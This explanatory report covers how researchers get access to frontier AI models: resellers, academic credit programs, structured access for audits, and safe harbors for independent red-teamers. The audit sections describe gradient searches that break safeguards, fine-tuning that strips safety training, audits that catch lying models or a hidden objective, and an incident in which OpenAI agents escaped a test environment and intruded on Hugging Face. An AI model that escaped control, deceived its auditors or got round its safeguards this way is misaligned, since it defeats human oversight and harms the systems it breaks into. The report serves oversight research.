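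Repeating the experiments wouldn't cost much. *Real Money, Fake Models* supposes for illustration that 56 of the papers need new experiments and estimates the total cost at $115,000 to $140,000, or at most $2,500 per paper. But authors in China can't rerun experiments on GPT or Gemini through official access.

The audit therefore recommends that coauthors in supported regions run the official queries, and that every paper name the service it used. OpenAI forbids customers to offer access from unsupported countries, so the coauthor would need to run the experiments personally rather than lend out an account. This works for a team with foreign partners but not for a student who has none. For Claude, the coauthor must also work for an organization that Anthropic accepts.

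### How much of this the access rules cause

The audit doesn't report why authors chose resellers, but two of its findings point to restricted access as a main reason. Most of the authors worked in places where access was restricted, and some resellers charged more than the official price. Reseller H charged 9% more for GPT-4o-mini, and reseller A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Customers paying these prices weren't saving money, so they probably couldn't open an official account or had no card that an official provider would accept.

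Price also matters. Other resellers offer Claude in China at a large discount, and people who can pay a relay in English with a credit card can often buy from the developer directly. If OpenAI and Google opened their APIs to Chinese universities, many researchers would probably switch, but some would stay with a cheaper reseller. Access rules and payment problems therefore probably explain most of the relay use by scientists in China, and price probably explains more of it elsewhere.

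An older study, *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), examined whether regional limits keep scientists from using a model. It searched preprints for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". It estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI didn't offer it. Authors who don't write in English every day have more reason to use ChatGPT, so the researchers also compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still higher in those without official access.

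The study concludes that the restrictions were ineffective in science. That may no longer be true, because the data predate both OpenAI's June 2024 move to block access from China and Anthropic's later enforcement. In addition, the study measured help with writing, which takes a few requests, whereas an experiment may take thousands.

### Africa, South Asia and Latin America

Researchers in Africa, South Asia and Latin America are rarely excluded outright. OpenAI and Google list every African country. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all serve every country in South Asia except Afghanistan, which only OpenAI lists. In Latin America, none of the three serves Cuba, only Google serves Venezuela, and Anthropic's April list also lacked Nicaragua. A scientist in Nairobi, Dhaka or Lima is more likely to have trouble paying by bank card or affording the service.

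There is little evidence on how these researchers manage without official access, since neither the CISPA audit nor the relay study set out to measure it. When Claude became available in Ethiopia, Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reported that developers would no longer need workarounds, but it gave no information about universities. Official availability lets Ethiopian researchers apply for credits and report which model they used. If Plu is right about Ethiopian cards, many of them will need credits or a university account to benefit.

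Open-weight models avoid both the access rules and the doubt about identity, because researchers can download a particular version and keep it. For some work, researchers lose little by using them. Reseller H charged more than OpenAI did for a model it sold as GPT-4o-mini, but the model's answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight Chinese model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on graduate-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%, but only 3.3% on competition mathematics, against 14.4%. A customer who needed only the science answers could have run Qwen directly and named it correctly in the paper.

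The best open-weight models need expensive chips, which a small university may not have. They also can't replace a closed model when the researcher wants to study that particular model. For example, testing Qwen won't show a safety tester in Tehran how Claude responds to an attack.

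## University access programs

A researcher access program gives academic or nonprofit researchers credits, seats or computing time. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government run the main ones open in late 2026. These programs make frontier models cheaper but mostly leave the models' safeguards in place. Some researchers also need their university's permission before they can use an award.

### What the programs offer

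| Program | What it grants | Who may apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months | Researchers at academic or other research organizations; nonprofits that do research | Quarterly review, then four to six weeks for the credits |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months | Faculty and postdocs in seven scientific fields | None given on the help page |
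| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | API credits | Researchers who study AI safety and alignment | Monthly review |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | 1 to 25 seats for 12 months, free or $15 a month each | Heads of research groups at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes | Usually within seven business days |
| NAIRR Pilot | Computing time, and API credits for some models, for 12 months | Researchers at US institutions | Monthly review |

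OpenAI reserves its API credits for research on the risks and social effects of AI. At GPT-5's late-2025 price, $1,000 in credits would have paid for almost nine experiments that each used 10 million input and 10 million output tokens. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff check that the applicant and the institution are legitimate. The award doesn't raise the account's rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given time. A researcher on the free tier must register a payment card to qualify for higher limits, even though the credits cover the cost.

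The credits are tied to the account and institution named in the application, so a postdoc who changes universities has to apply again. The FAQ mentions no exemption from OpenAI's photo-ID check, so a researcher who can't pass it could receive credits but be unable to use them on models that require the check.

OpenAI has made its free ChatGPT seats less generous since it launched them in July 2026. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, it promised free access to 10,000 researchers that summer and 100,000 through 2027. Each could use GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and invite four collaborators from the same institution. The November terms, in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, reduce this to two collaborators for new awards but allow them to work at another institution. Applicants must have published in their field in the past three years, and they sign in with their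 institutional email address.

Anthropic verifies only the head of a research group, who then invites the other members. Its *Claude Team plan for scientists* adds a monthly API credit of $20 for each free seat and $100 for each $15 seat, up to $500 per group. Five paid seats would cost a group $75 a month and give it the full $500 credit, or $6,000 a year, which is six times OpenAI's largest grant. But Anthropic has opened only 10,000 seats so far, enough for 400 groups if each takes 25.

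In 2024, Anthropic asked applicants to its program for safety researchers to provide their institution and role, a short research plan, and links to earlier alignment research. It promised a reply within a few business days, but demand later grew too large for that. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* mentions thousands of applications a month, which staff review on the first Monday of each month.

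The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot is a public program led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It began in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, according to GovExec (2026), but NSF is now making it permanent. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which leads the work.

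Researchers can use NAIRR to get time on hundreds of advanced chips or API credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*.

NAIRR is open to more kinds of institution than the companies' programs. The call for proposals in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists nonprofits and federal, state, local and tribal agencies as eligible. According to a copy on the grants site Granted AI, applicants must also use an institutional email address, and graduate students need a letter from a faculty advisor.

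### Cheaper access with the same blocks

A grant doesn't usually change what a model will answer. Anthropic tells participants in AI for Science, its credit program for scientific projects, that they get no exemption from its usage policy, even for red teaming. If too many of an organization's prompts violate the policy, Anthropic takes its normal enforcement action. The company appears to apply the same rule to its program for safety researchers.

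OpenAI's position is harder to follow in practice. It invites proposals on how people could misuse its API and what kinds of red teaming would help, but it holds researchers to its ordinary usage policies. Researchers who lose access by mistake have to appeal. Their credits expire after a year, and OpenAI doesn't extend them.

Researchers who need weaker safeguards must apply for them separately. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* points to its verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A biologist with a free Claude seat may therefore have to pass two reviews, one for free access and one for weaker safeguards. Credits also don't give access to unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for a few partners that test them before launch.

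A laboratory can partly avoid the blocks by using NAIRR computing time to run an open-weight model without a company's filters. If it chooses API credits for Claude or GPT instead, the companies' usual rules presumably apply.

### The authorization-gap study

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what happens between an award and permission to use it, a stage Lavinda calls the "authorization gap". The AI company controls the award and the university controls what its staff may do with it, so neither sees the whole process.

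Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 programs on September 19, 2026, and kept the ten that offered frontier models or computing for AI, named academic or nonprofit researchers, published their terms openly, and accepted applications then or in a future round. Of the other five, three had closed and two offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI. The ten include all five programs in the table above.

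An AI model helped to code each program's documents in two separate passes. Neither pass had access to the other's results.

| Finding | Programs, first pass | Programs, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least one stated eligibility rule | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Firm filter by type of institution | 5 | 5 |
| No stated duration | 6 | 6 |
| No reported measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| No statement of who is liable | 5 | 7 |
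| No clear route from award to use that is independent of the university | 8 | 9 |

Lavinda had expected to find many hidden prerequisites but found only three across all ten programs. A step counted as a hidden prerequisite if it appeared in the program's procedure but not in its eligibility rules, and the researcher could not complete it alone. The low count shows that the programs themselves have few hidden prerequisites, but it excludes steps that only the university requires, so researchers may still face obstacles at their universities.

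Some programs state their duration on other pages, which weakens the finding about duration. Argonne's call for proposals gives 12 months for NAIRR projects, and Anthropic's July help page gives six months for AI for Science credits. Applicants who knew where to look could therefore have found at least two of the six missing durations at the time. OpenAI has since published a 12-month limit for its academic seats.

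The count of three programs with a measure of use may be slightly too high. It includes OpenAI's academic seats, but OpenAI's figures describe scientists' use of ChatGPT in general. The other two are a University of Toronto program that awards Claude credits and a computing program run by a Connecticut consortium.

The last row of the table needs the most caution because it combines definite obstacles with possible and unclear ones. Only the Claude Team plan was rated a definite obstacle, and only in one of the two passes. Toronto's program was the only one that both passes rated as having a clear route. The row shows that most programs don't explain the route, but it doesn't show that most researchers fail to get access.

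Lavinda measured agreement between the passes with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score was 1 for duration and institution filters, but only 0.275 for the route from award to use and 0.231 for the number of eligibility conditions, which was 54 in one pass and 37 in the other. Even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than agreement between two people would be, because two AI-assisted passes can make the same mistake.

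### One award and an unanswered request

Lavinda also describes a single case, in which Lavinda was the applicant. Anthropic's program had awarded a 25-seat workspace to Lavinda's research group at a US university. Under the university's policy, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, and vendor management would handle the review.

Lavinda followed the policy. In the request, Lavinda proposed that supervised students use the workspace with scientific literature, public datasets and other unrestricted information, and asked whether this complied with the rules and what approval it needed. The system automatically opened a ticket.

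Eighteen days later, nobody had given a substantive answer, asked for documents or said who would decide. The university still hadn't replied when Lavinda published the paper.

In this case, a researcher followed a published policy without receiving a decision, but one university is not enough to tell how often this happens. Lavinda had a personal interest in the outcome and saw only one side of the process, so staff may have been working on the request without Lavinda knowing. The saved screenshots don't show the start date, which comes only from Lavinda's account. Eighteen days is not especially long for a university review, but this one may have lasted longer.

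### Delays at the company and at the university

Anthropic had made the award before Lavinda asked for approval, so the university was responsible for all 18 days. A faster identity check at Anthropic would not have shortened that time.

Other delays come from the provider, mostly from its review schedule. A researcher who applied for OpenAI's credits on April 1 would have to wait for the June review and would probably get the credits in July or August. NAIRR decides by the end of the month on proposals that arrive by the 15th, so missing that deadline by a day can lengthen the wait from about two weeks to six. Checking the applicant's identity may take only a small part of this time.

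Some universities have made their own step quick or easy to find:

- The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* appeared five days after Anthropic launched the plan. It gives researchers a contact address and explains which kinds of data they may put into Claude.
- Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, usually answers requests for a US-hosted model within three to five business days and approves most of them, according to *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025). Applicants must explain why a model hosted in the EU would not do, and students need a teacher's authorization.
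- The University of Oxford runs its own OpenAI API account under an enterprise agreement and offers researchers up to $50 of exploratory use over six months. A researcher who joins that account probably doesn't need to verify a separate one.

Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), the award's 12 months normally begin at sign-up, so a laboratory that then waits two months for its university's permission loses a sixth of them. Anthropic may also end the discount after 90 days without use. Requests that Claude refuses don't count as use, which could matter to a group that mainly tests safeguards.

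The rules of AI for Science make applicants responsible for getting their university's approval. Anthropic requires them to promise that they have every consent they need from their employer or institution. A scientist in Lavinda's position would have had no answer to base that promise on.

### Who is left out

Requiring a university affiliation lets an AI company verify applicants with little work, because the university has already hired or enrolled them and can discipline them. Affiliation doesn't prove good intentions, and fraudsters exploit educational accounts too.

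The rule is hardest on researchers who work alone. OpenAI's credit program requires an active affiliation with a research organization, but nonprofits that do research count, so an independent safety tester might qualify by joining a small one. The head of a research group must apply for the Claude plan, and a faculty member or postdoc must apply for OpenAI's academic seats. A doctoral student can use either one only if someone senior applies first.

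Social media companies have used similar filters. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) found that Reddit's research program favored applicants affiliated with an institution, which could exclude civil-society groups and other public-interest researchers. X, formerly Twitter, ended its academic program in 2023, two years after starting it. AI companies can also withdraw their programs. Anthropic's terms, for example, allow it to close the Claude offer to new applicants at any time.

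Small colleges are often eligible but have fewer staff to handle the application. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023. Those universities also employ many of the country's researchers, so the figure doesn't show how many others wanted access and failed to get it. But Allen and Taufer point out that faculty with little administrative support must do more of the paperwork themselves, often on top of heavy teaching.

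OpenAI's July terms required "a high level of research activity", which would have excluded many small colleges. On its November help page, OpenAI asks for an "eligible academic institution" without saying whether the research requirement still applies. The requirement for a recent publication may also exclude people who mostly teach.

Universities outside rich countries face different obstacles. NAIRR accepts only US institutions. OpenAI and Anthropic accept applicants from any country they support, but Anthropic requires a valid payment method even for free seats, so a scientist in Ethiopia could be approved and still not get access for lack of one. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers at poorer universities and in the Global South often depend on free versions of commercial models, which companies can restrict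 or withdraw at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic don't break down their awards by country on their program pages, so outsiders can't tell how many of these researchers the programs reach.

OpenAI's academic seats cover only science, engineering and mathematics, so an economist who studies how AI affects jobs could not apply for one but could apply for the company's $1,000 in credits.

### Measuring whether researchers can use their awards

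NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF, and Anthropic counts the seats it has opened. These figures show how much the programs have given out, but not how much of it researchers have used. Lavinda proposes that programs also report:

- the first-use rate, or the share of awards that lead to substantive use
- the time from award to first use
- whether the university has cleared the work, is still deciding, or doesn't need to
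- whether the work is still active after a fixed period, such as 90 days
- who is responsible for added users, data restrictions and running the workspace

Suppose a program awards 1,000 workspaces and 700 groups start using them. The first-use rate is 70%, but that doesn't show why the other 300 groups haven't started. If 180 of them are waiting for university approval, that is the main problem. If most already have approval, the program should look for failed ID checks, rejected payment cards or a loss of interest.

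The time to first use can mislead if a program reports it alone. For example, if 60 of 100 groups start within three days and the other 40 never start, the median among those that started would look excellent, at three days or less. Reporting the first-use rate as well would show that 40 groups never started.

Anthropic could already calculate some of these figures, because it tracks whether each group has used Claude in the past 90 days. Its test is easy to pass, since one answered request from any member of a 25-person group is enough.

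All five measures cover only what happens after an award, so they would reveal little about people whom a check wrongly rejected. If the program in the first example had turned away 100 legitimate applicants, its first-use rate would still be 70%. To show those rejections, companies would also have to publish the numbers of applications, refusals and successful appeals, broken down by country and type of institution.

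## Structured access: matching access to the research

Credits and free seats make ordinary access cheaper, but some studies need access that no ordinary account includes. Structured access gives outsiders the access their work needs through a controlled interface, without handing over the model. Toby Shevlane described the idea in *Structured access* (2022) as an alternative to publishing AI systems openly. The developer restricts how people can use the system and stops them from altering or copying it to escape the restrictions. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving safe ones available.

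With structured access, a company decides whether each person may use its model and how much of it they need. It can then reserve its strictest identity checks for the people who need the most access.

### What researchers needed in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to find out how much access researchers need. They started with safety papers published since 2020 by five AI organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They kept the relevant ones and added relevant papers that cited them, for a total of 66. They then recorded how the researchers behind each paper had accessed the models they studied.

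| Who wrote the paper | Model built by their own organization | API | Open-weight model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Academia | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Industry and academia together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent researchers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 44 papers on alignment (making models act as their users want) or interpretability (explaining how models work inside) relied on an API alone. The sample began with AI companies' own publications, so it probably overrepresents safety researchers who can study a model their employer built. It also can't include studies that nobody was able to do.

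Bucknall and Trager's interviews with 12 researchers partly fill that gap. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. One described "entire projects that we might have done" with better access. Eight of the 12 complained that companies revealed too little about the models behind their APIs. In one published case, an author attributed a model's odd behavior to training with human feedback, then learned that the developer hadn't trained that model this way.

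The study sorts access into five categories: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting background material such as training data. It then proposes a research API, a service for outside researchers with these additions to an ordinary API:

- facts about each model's size, training data and fine-tuning
- the probabilities behind each answer, and control over how the model chooses its words
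- old versions that stay available after new ones come out
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of how the company's procedure works
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Only the most trusted researchers would get sensitive information, and they would have to keep it confidential, which could limit what they publish. Keeping old model versions available involves less risk and would help anyone who wants to repeat an experiment.

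The proposed API would not give access to a model's internals, which Bucknall and Trager considered too sensitive while the methods for studying them were immature. This would exclude much interpretability research, which accounted for 25 of the 66 papers, more than any other field.

### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a researcher sends text and reads the answers. This is enough to measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests. Such testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out. If a tester sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000, by the statistical "rule of three"). A model that answers 10 million such requests a day could still fail up to about 10,000 times. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, who wouldn't choose their requests at random.

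The next level adds output probabilities. Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*).

*T*, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With these numbers, a researcher can measure how close a model came to complying when it refused. If a harmful answer starts with a token that has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a tester who sees only text needs about 1,000 attempts on average to see it once, but can find it with one request if the probabilities are also visible.

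Fine-tuning lets researchers train a model further on examples they choose, so they can test how easily someone could remove its safeguards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning can also reveal dangerous abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed.

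Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. With text alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a pattern, but access to activations lets the auditor test whether the model's internal state differs between conservative and liberal users at all. If it doesn't, the model can't be adapting to that difference. Researchers can also switch off part of a model and see whether its behavior changes.

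A researcher with a model's full weights can search for the input that most reliably breaks its safeguards. Software can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the result, which makes the search far more efficient than trial and error. Such searches find strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would almost certainly never try.

The researcher doesn't necessarily need a copy of the weights for this. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer runs the researcher's software on its own servers, so the researcher can't copy the model. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement supports every kind of attack, fine-tuning and internal study that full access does.

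### Where copying gets easier

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, convened a task force on these risks with funding from Google. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on 39 experts and three workshops. The table shows some of the report's ratings. "Rebuilding" means learning enough about how a company made a model to make a similar one.

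| Kind of access | Copying the model | Rebuilding it | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and probabilities | Medium | Low | Not rated | High |
| Reading internals, including weights | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | High | High |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low |

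The ratings are expert judgments, and the report says some of the threats are hypothetical. But the high rating for reading internals makes sense, because a thief with the weights gets the whole model in one download. The three laboratories Anthropic accused in February needed 16 million exchanges to extract part of what Claude could do.

Hiding a model's weights doesn't fully protect them. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with broad access to activations can work out the weights approximately. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a few weights is probably harmless, but that some other internal values could be enough to reconstruct a model. They suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

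Identity checks therefore protect the most when a researcher wants to read a model's internals. They also take little effort in that case, because few people need that access. A company gains much less by requiring a passport for a modest number of text queries, since any paying customer can buy the same answers. Output probabilities fall in between, because they give someone trying to copy the model more information per request than text does.

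A model can leak even when the researchers who receive it have been vetted. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not take it back. If the researchers had used the model on Meta's servers instead of receiving a copy, a dishonest one would have had much less to leak.

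Hurel and colleagues also point out that thieves can steal an approved evaluator's login or use an account that should have expired. They recommend hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, staff screening, and protected computing environments from which nobody can export data. A testing company could manage most of this, but an independent researcher may have no staff to screen and nobody to run a security program.

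Their recommendation that contracts ban "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation could also hamper research, because a researcher has to save a model's answers to analyze them and let others check the results. A contract would need to say how many answers a researcher may keep and for how long.

### Whether queries alone are enough

As far as the public knew by early 2024, companies had mostly given outside auditors black-box access, which let them send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a model may look safe only because of a filter that an attacker could get past.

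Black-box tests are also easier to game. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve this, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers. Auditors who find a problem through black-box tests also learn little about its cause, which makes it harder to fix.

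Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to see a model's internals and what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor who knows what the company has already tested can spend time on what it missed.

Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for query access as the minimum. Queries show how a particular system behaves, work on any kind of model, and expose less of a company's property than deeper access does. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since query access can be necessary without being sufficient.

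The two papers disagree about how far an auditor can trust a system's answers. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That holds only if the company treats the auditor like any other customer. In September, the US agencies advised companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected extractors. A company that followed this advice might also alter the answers it gives an auditor.

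### Controlled interfaces and secure rooms

Companies object to deeper access mainly because outsiders might leak the model or its trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection.

One option is a better interface. A company could give auditors a mock version of the model and its data for writing and debugging their tests, then run the finished tests on the real model. The auditors would see the results but never the weights. At the time of the proposal, it was still an unsolved problem to build an interface flexible enough for research that also prevented users from reconstructing the model.

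Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who inspect nuclear facilities on site. Researchers can explore a model more freely in a secure room than through an interface, but they have to travel to the company. A researcher in Nairobi might need a visa and money for several weeks of travel to do work that a colleague in San Francisco could do locally.

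The third protection is legal. Financial auditors who see confidential accounts are bound by contracts, professional standards and rules against conflicts of interest. AI companies already rely on confidentiality agreements with their employees, who may pose a greater risk than auditors because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

Together, these measures answer much of the security objection, but they don't make companies want the scrutiny. In 2021 Google told the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to check an AI system than access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

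### How much access an audit needs

Auditors sometimes need more queries or computing power rather than more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how access trades off against the number of queries and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see and use.

In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the difference in treatment is a property of the model's outputs.

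In another test, the auditor had to catch a developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor's detection score would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Auditors who saw only the model's final predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score increased detection by 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers added about 0.11 more.

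The last task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. Without internal activations, the auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples. With activations from a single layer, they scored 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing on average, so a company could give an auditor most of the benefit by exposing one layer.

A company that won't reveal a model's internals could therefore offer researchers credits for more queries instead if they are studying discrimination, but no number of queries would replace access to the internals if they are looking for faked answers.

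The experiments are very different from a real audit. The models in the two non-language tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and the lie detectors were trained on models that had been told to lie. On other kinds of lies, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and deeper access sometimes made the score worse. A researcher who passes strict vetting to read a model's activations may still miss a kind of deception that nobody has studied.

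Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only API access didn't. Results like this weaken the 2023 argument for leaving model internals out of a research API.

### What the law requires

No measure in the table gives an individual researcher a right to study a model of their choice.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it says about outside evaluators |
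|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must have them evaluated and tested for weaknesses |
| EU Code of Practice for such models | Voluntary commitments linked to the Act | Signatories promise independent evaluators sufficient access |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Large developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill | Would require audits of frontier AI companies |

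The Code of Practice goes furthest on access. According to Hurel and colleagues, its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including model internals and versions without safeguards where appropriate. But "sufficient" has no agreed definition, so a company could argue that an API key is enough, and an evaluator who disagreed would have no standard to cite.

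California's law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. A company can comply by describing how it uses outside evaluators, even if it gives them very little access. The report says California needs to strengthen its evaluation system. It also notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

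The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, is only a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Whether a company can refuse its critics

A company can usually decide which outsiders get more access than ordinary customers. It can turn down a critic without giving a reason, or accept the critic but restrict the research. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for access and describe companies' decisions as ad hoc.

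A 2026 case shows how tightly access can be restricted. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The incident also fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, which cover a narrow set of critical safety incidents.

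OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, and the three researchers working in its offices probably learned things that no API customer could have. But OpenAI, as the subject of the research, had a say in the questions and could edit the answers. Identity checks don't address that problem, since OpenAI already knew who the researchers were.

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators embedded in companies, who see a great deal, and many outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. A company that relied only on embedded evaluators could favor people it expected to be agreeable, while relying only on outsiders would leave the deepest questions to its own staff.

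### A neutral body to choose researchers

Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's research could weigh each proposal's benefits against its drawbacks. Researchers who had earned more trust could get deeper access, but never more than their project required. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that someone would still have to decide what counts as research and who belongs in each tier. A board that the company appointed and paid might also be slow to approve a study that could embarrass the company.

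Their other option is an outside organization that mediates between companies and researchers. It could set common rules, so that a researcher wouldn't have to satisfy OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately. It could also check identity documents and tell the company only that an applicant had qualified. A safety tester who fears a lasting ban could then work without giving a passport to the company under study. The organization would need a way to bar people who abused their access, because the company could no longer ban them by name.

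The EU already uses a neutral decision-maker for research on very large online platforms. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request non-public data under the Digital Services Act by applying to a national regulator rather than to the platform. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The research must concern risks to society that the law covers, and the request must be proportionate.

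If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data. It can ask for a change within 15 days, but only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The platform can't refuse because it dislikes the researcher's earlier work.

An AI company could claim that almost any request for internals threatens a trade secret, so the exception would matter more than it does for platforms. The duty to propose an alternative would limit the exception. A company that refused to release activations might have to run the researcher's software on its own servers, as structured access was meant to allow. The regulator would need staff who could tell whether that was technically possible.

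A neutral body would also depend on governments. The UK AI Security Institute was independent of the companies whose models it tested, but it still lost early access when the White House objected. A scheme based in one country could face the same problem with models from another.

The European rules would leave out some of the people who most need a neutral decision, because researchers without an institution can't apply for a platform's internal data, however good their record. The law has a separate route to publicly accessible data that doesn't require membership in a research organization. A similar arrangement for AI could let unaffiliated testers use text and output probabilities under light checks, and require an institutional affiliation or a secure room only for work on a model's internals.

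## Protection for independent safety testers

Many independent safety testers start without asking permission. They open an ordinary account and send a public model requests it should refuse. This looks to the company like a customer breaking its usage policy, so it may close the account. If the ban is tied to the tester's passport, opening a new account won't help.

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. A group of researchers asked AI companies for one in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic already had limited versions for people looking for ordinary software bugs, but their protection for people who test a model's behavior is still incomplete.

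### What testers risked in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls for protection for independent safety testers. It reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers prohibited attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and didn't make clear when they would tolerate research. The developers could also close a tester's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

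The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot developer Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, repeatedly suspending an artist whose tests had shown what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspended testers could lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and opening a new account was difficult because companies blocked payment cards and email addresses.

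The threat also affected what people chose to study. Some testers waited to see whether others got into trouble before trying a method themselves. Others had an incentive to study milder problems, such as text instead of offensive images, or to share their findings only with personal contacts.

This evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. It leaves out people who gave up on such work, so it may understate the deterrent effect. It also doesn't show how often companies suspended testers. Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

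Testers feared lawsuits too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows civil suits against people who bypass technical protections. The closest example from AI was OpenAI's argument in court that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright suit.

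In 2022 the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, as Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne pointed out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. For example, a tester who checks whether a chatbot gives racist answers isn't looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

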